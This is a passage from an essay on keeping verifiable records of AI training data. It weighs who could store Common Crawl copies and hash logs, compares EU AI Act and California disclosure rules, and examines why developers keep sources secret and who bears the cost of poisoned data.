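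A donor can influence a foundation without giving orders, because a foundation that needs next year's gift has a reason not to annoy the giver. *Financing Common Crawl* (Card) suggests that large technology companies may become the archive's main direct beneficiaries. Independent timestamps somewhat reduce the risk of donor influence, because a donor can no longer have an old page changed without leaving evidence. They don't show why the crawler visited one site and skipped another. That choice matters because the archive covers a very small part of the web, according to the project's main crawl engineer in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024).

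Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train models, is buying Hugging Face. It confirmed the $12.93 billion purchase on 3 September 2026 and promised to leave the company open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia also publishes its own models and datasets, including a dataset that Common Crawl hosts. If Hugging Face started to refuse unlogged datasets, it would have to apply the rule to its owner, its owner's customers and their competitors. If others ran public logs, outsiders could at least check whether Hugging Face applied the rule equally.

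### A library, an industry body or a network

The existing keepers could remain, but a more permanent system might give the work to a different kind of organisation.

| Keeper | Cost | Independence | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public archive or national library | About $2.4 million a year per full copy at the price above, plus staff | Independent of AI companies, dependent on a government | Often has a legal right to collect pages, but not to give copies away |
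| Industry body | Members share it | Members write the rules for their own data | Low if it keeps only hashes, high if it keeps copyrighted pages |
| Distributed network | Low for hashes, high for content because many members store it | No single owner, though somebody maintains the software | Unclear who must answer a removal request |

National libraries are probably the best keepers of content. Many countries already let theirs copy websites, and libraries are used to preserving material for centuries. Their weakness is limited access. In Britain, readers usually have to visit a library to see web pages collected under this right, so a developer couldn't download them. But a check only requires the library to confirm the hash of the club's mite page on a given date, which it could do without handing over the page.

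A library is also a single point of failure. A ransomware attack in October 2023 shut down the British Library's online services, and the UK Web Archive was unavailable for many months. A government might pressure its own library to remove embarrassing pages, so a record held abroad would be a useful safeguard.

An industry body could move faster, since its members have the engineers and the data. C2PA shows that competitors can agree on a technical standard. Its enforcement record is less encouraging, because several large platforms have removed the credentials it was designed to preserve. Competition authorities might also scrutinize competitors that agree to refuse somebody's data.

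Distributed networks avoid a single owner, but they are poorly suited to storing the pages themselves. Five full copies of Common Crawl would cost about $12 million a year to store. If the pages included an abuse image, no one could guarantee that every member of the network had deleted it, and each member might be liable. Networks are much better suited to storing hashes, as the Bitcoin timestamps show.

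The best arrangement is therefore probably to have separate organizations keep the pages and record the roots. The pages need an identifiable keeper with a contact address, because someone has to be responsible for removals. Several unrelated log operators should record the roots, since they hold no content and so face less legal risk. Chrome's two-operator rule would work here too. Before accepting a snapshot, a developer could require that at least two operators, in different countries and with different funders, had recorded the same root.

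### What the law now requires

The European Union and California require developers to publish some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

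| Detail | EU summary | California statement |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets, general description of the others | High-level summary, including sources or owners |
| Websites | The top 10% of domains the developer crawled, by amount of content | No list of websites |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
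| Hashes | No | No |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated in the act |

The Commission's template is quite coarse. For text, developers choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so they give the same answer for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens as for one trained on 9 trillion. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used for that type of content. If a developer took 11 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 330 billion tokens, and the developer could leave the whole German Commons, which has 155 billion, unnamed.

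The domain list leaves out even more. A developer that crawled 40 million domains would name only 4 million. Small companies need to name only 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000, whichever is lower. The list is unlikely to include a beekeeping club's site with a few dozen pages, or a cheap domain that somebody bought to plant false text. It also covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone else to crawl, so a developer that relied on Common Crawl can name the archive without listing its domains.

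Even if the club's domain did appear, a user would learn only that the developer had taken something from the site, not which page, when, or whether the page recommended 5 ml or 50 ml. The summary contains no hash to compare with a stored copy, and no outsider has to confirm that it is complete. The Commission can ask for more information and check whether a developer has met its duties, but a hospital that uses the model can't.

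EU lawmakers wrote the rule for a different purpose, which was to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. They wanted a broad summary, and said in the preamble that it need not be technically detailed. The summary does help a newspaper find out whether a developer crawled its site heavily. California's law also requires disclosure to the public, but doesn't give anyone a way to test the data.

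Open projects were among the first to comply. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, published an EU summary, as did Hugging Face for its small model SmolLM3. Both had already made their data sources public, so the summaries revealed little new. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements that describe broad categories, such as public web data and licensed material, but do not list every dataset. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, claiming it would expose trade secrets. It is unclear how many other developers have complied with either law, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

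### Why developers keep their sources secret

Developers have several reasons for secrecy, and some are good. Choosing and mixing data well takes years of experiments, and a full list of sources would give competitors the result. This is a fair objection to publishing the list, but it does not apply to a salted Merkle root, which commits the developer to a particular dataset without revealing its contents. The developer could then show the contents to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

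Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive for secrecy. A log that proved which articles were in a corpus would be excellent evidence for publishers that wanted to sue. Developers can reasonably argue that honest record-keepers would then face more claims than careless ones. But courts can already order developers to hand over their training records, so secrecy mostly delays those claims. It would be fairer to settle what developers owe for training, because otherwise the copyright dispute also keeps buyers from checking for poisoned data.

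A third worry is that publishing the list of sites would show attackers which ones to target. Publishing next month's crawl schedule would be unwise. But an attacker can already search Common Crawl's public index and test text against published filters, so hiding the list after training has finished gives little extra protection. Developers could publish the list after a delay.

Data Leverage favours attestations but accepts that they will make training and evaluation more expensive. Hashing a corpus is cheap, but staff would have to record where each document came from through every round of filtering, and old datasets may lack that information. A rule that applied only to new datasets, like Chrome's rule for new certificates, would avoid most of that work.

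Publishers' main interest is payment rather than disclosure, and they can point to how few visitors AI companies send them. In July 2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a website, according to Cloudflare figures cited by PPC Land. That month, Cloudflare began letting websites charge AI crawlers for access. Payment could help with trust, because a paid supplier has a contract and a reason to sign what it delivers. It could also make the open crawl worse if reliable newspapers charge for access while propaganda sites stay free.

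The organisations that use the models carry much of the risk. If a farm adviser's chatbot recommends 50 ml, the adviser loses customers and the beekeepers lose their bees, while the developer may never hear about it. Buyers can't see which developer checked its data, so they have no reason to pay more to the one that did. A developer that pays for verification therefore gets little in return.

Common Crawl, the archive that everybody uses, has the same problem. Ten large developers could pay for five full copies of it at about $1.2 million each a year, but each developer would benefit just as much if the other nine paid. Certificate authorities were also tempted to let others pay for logs until Chrome began refusing unlogged certificates. After that, they needed working logs to sell certificates that Chrome would accept.
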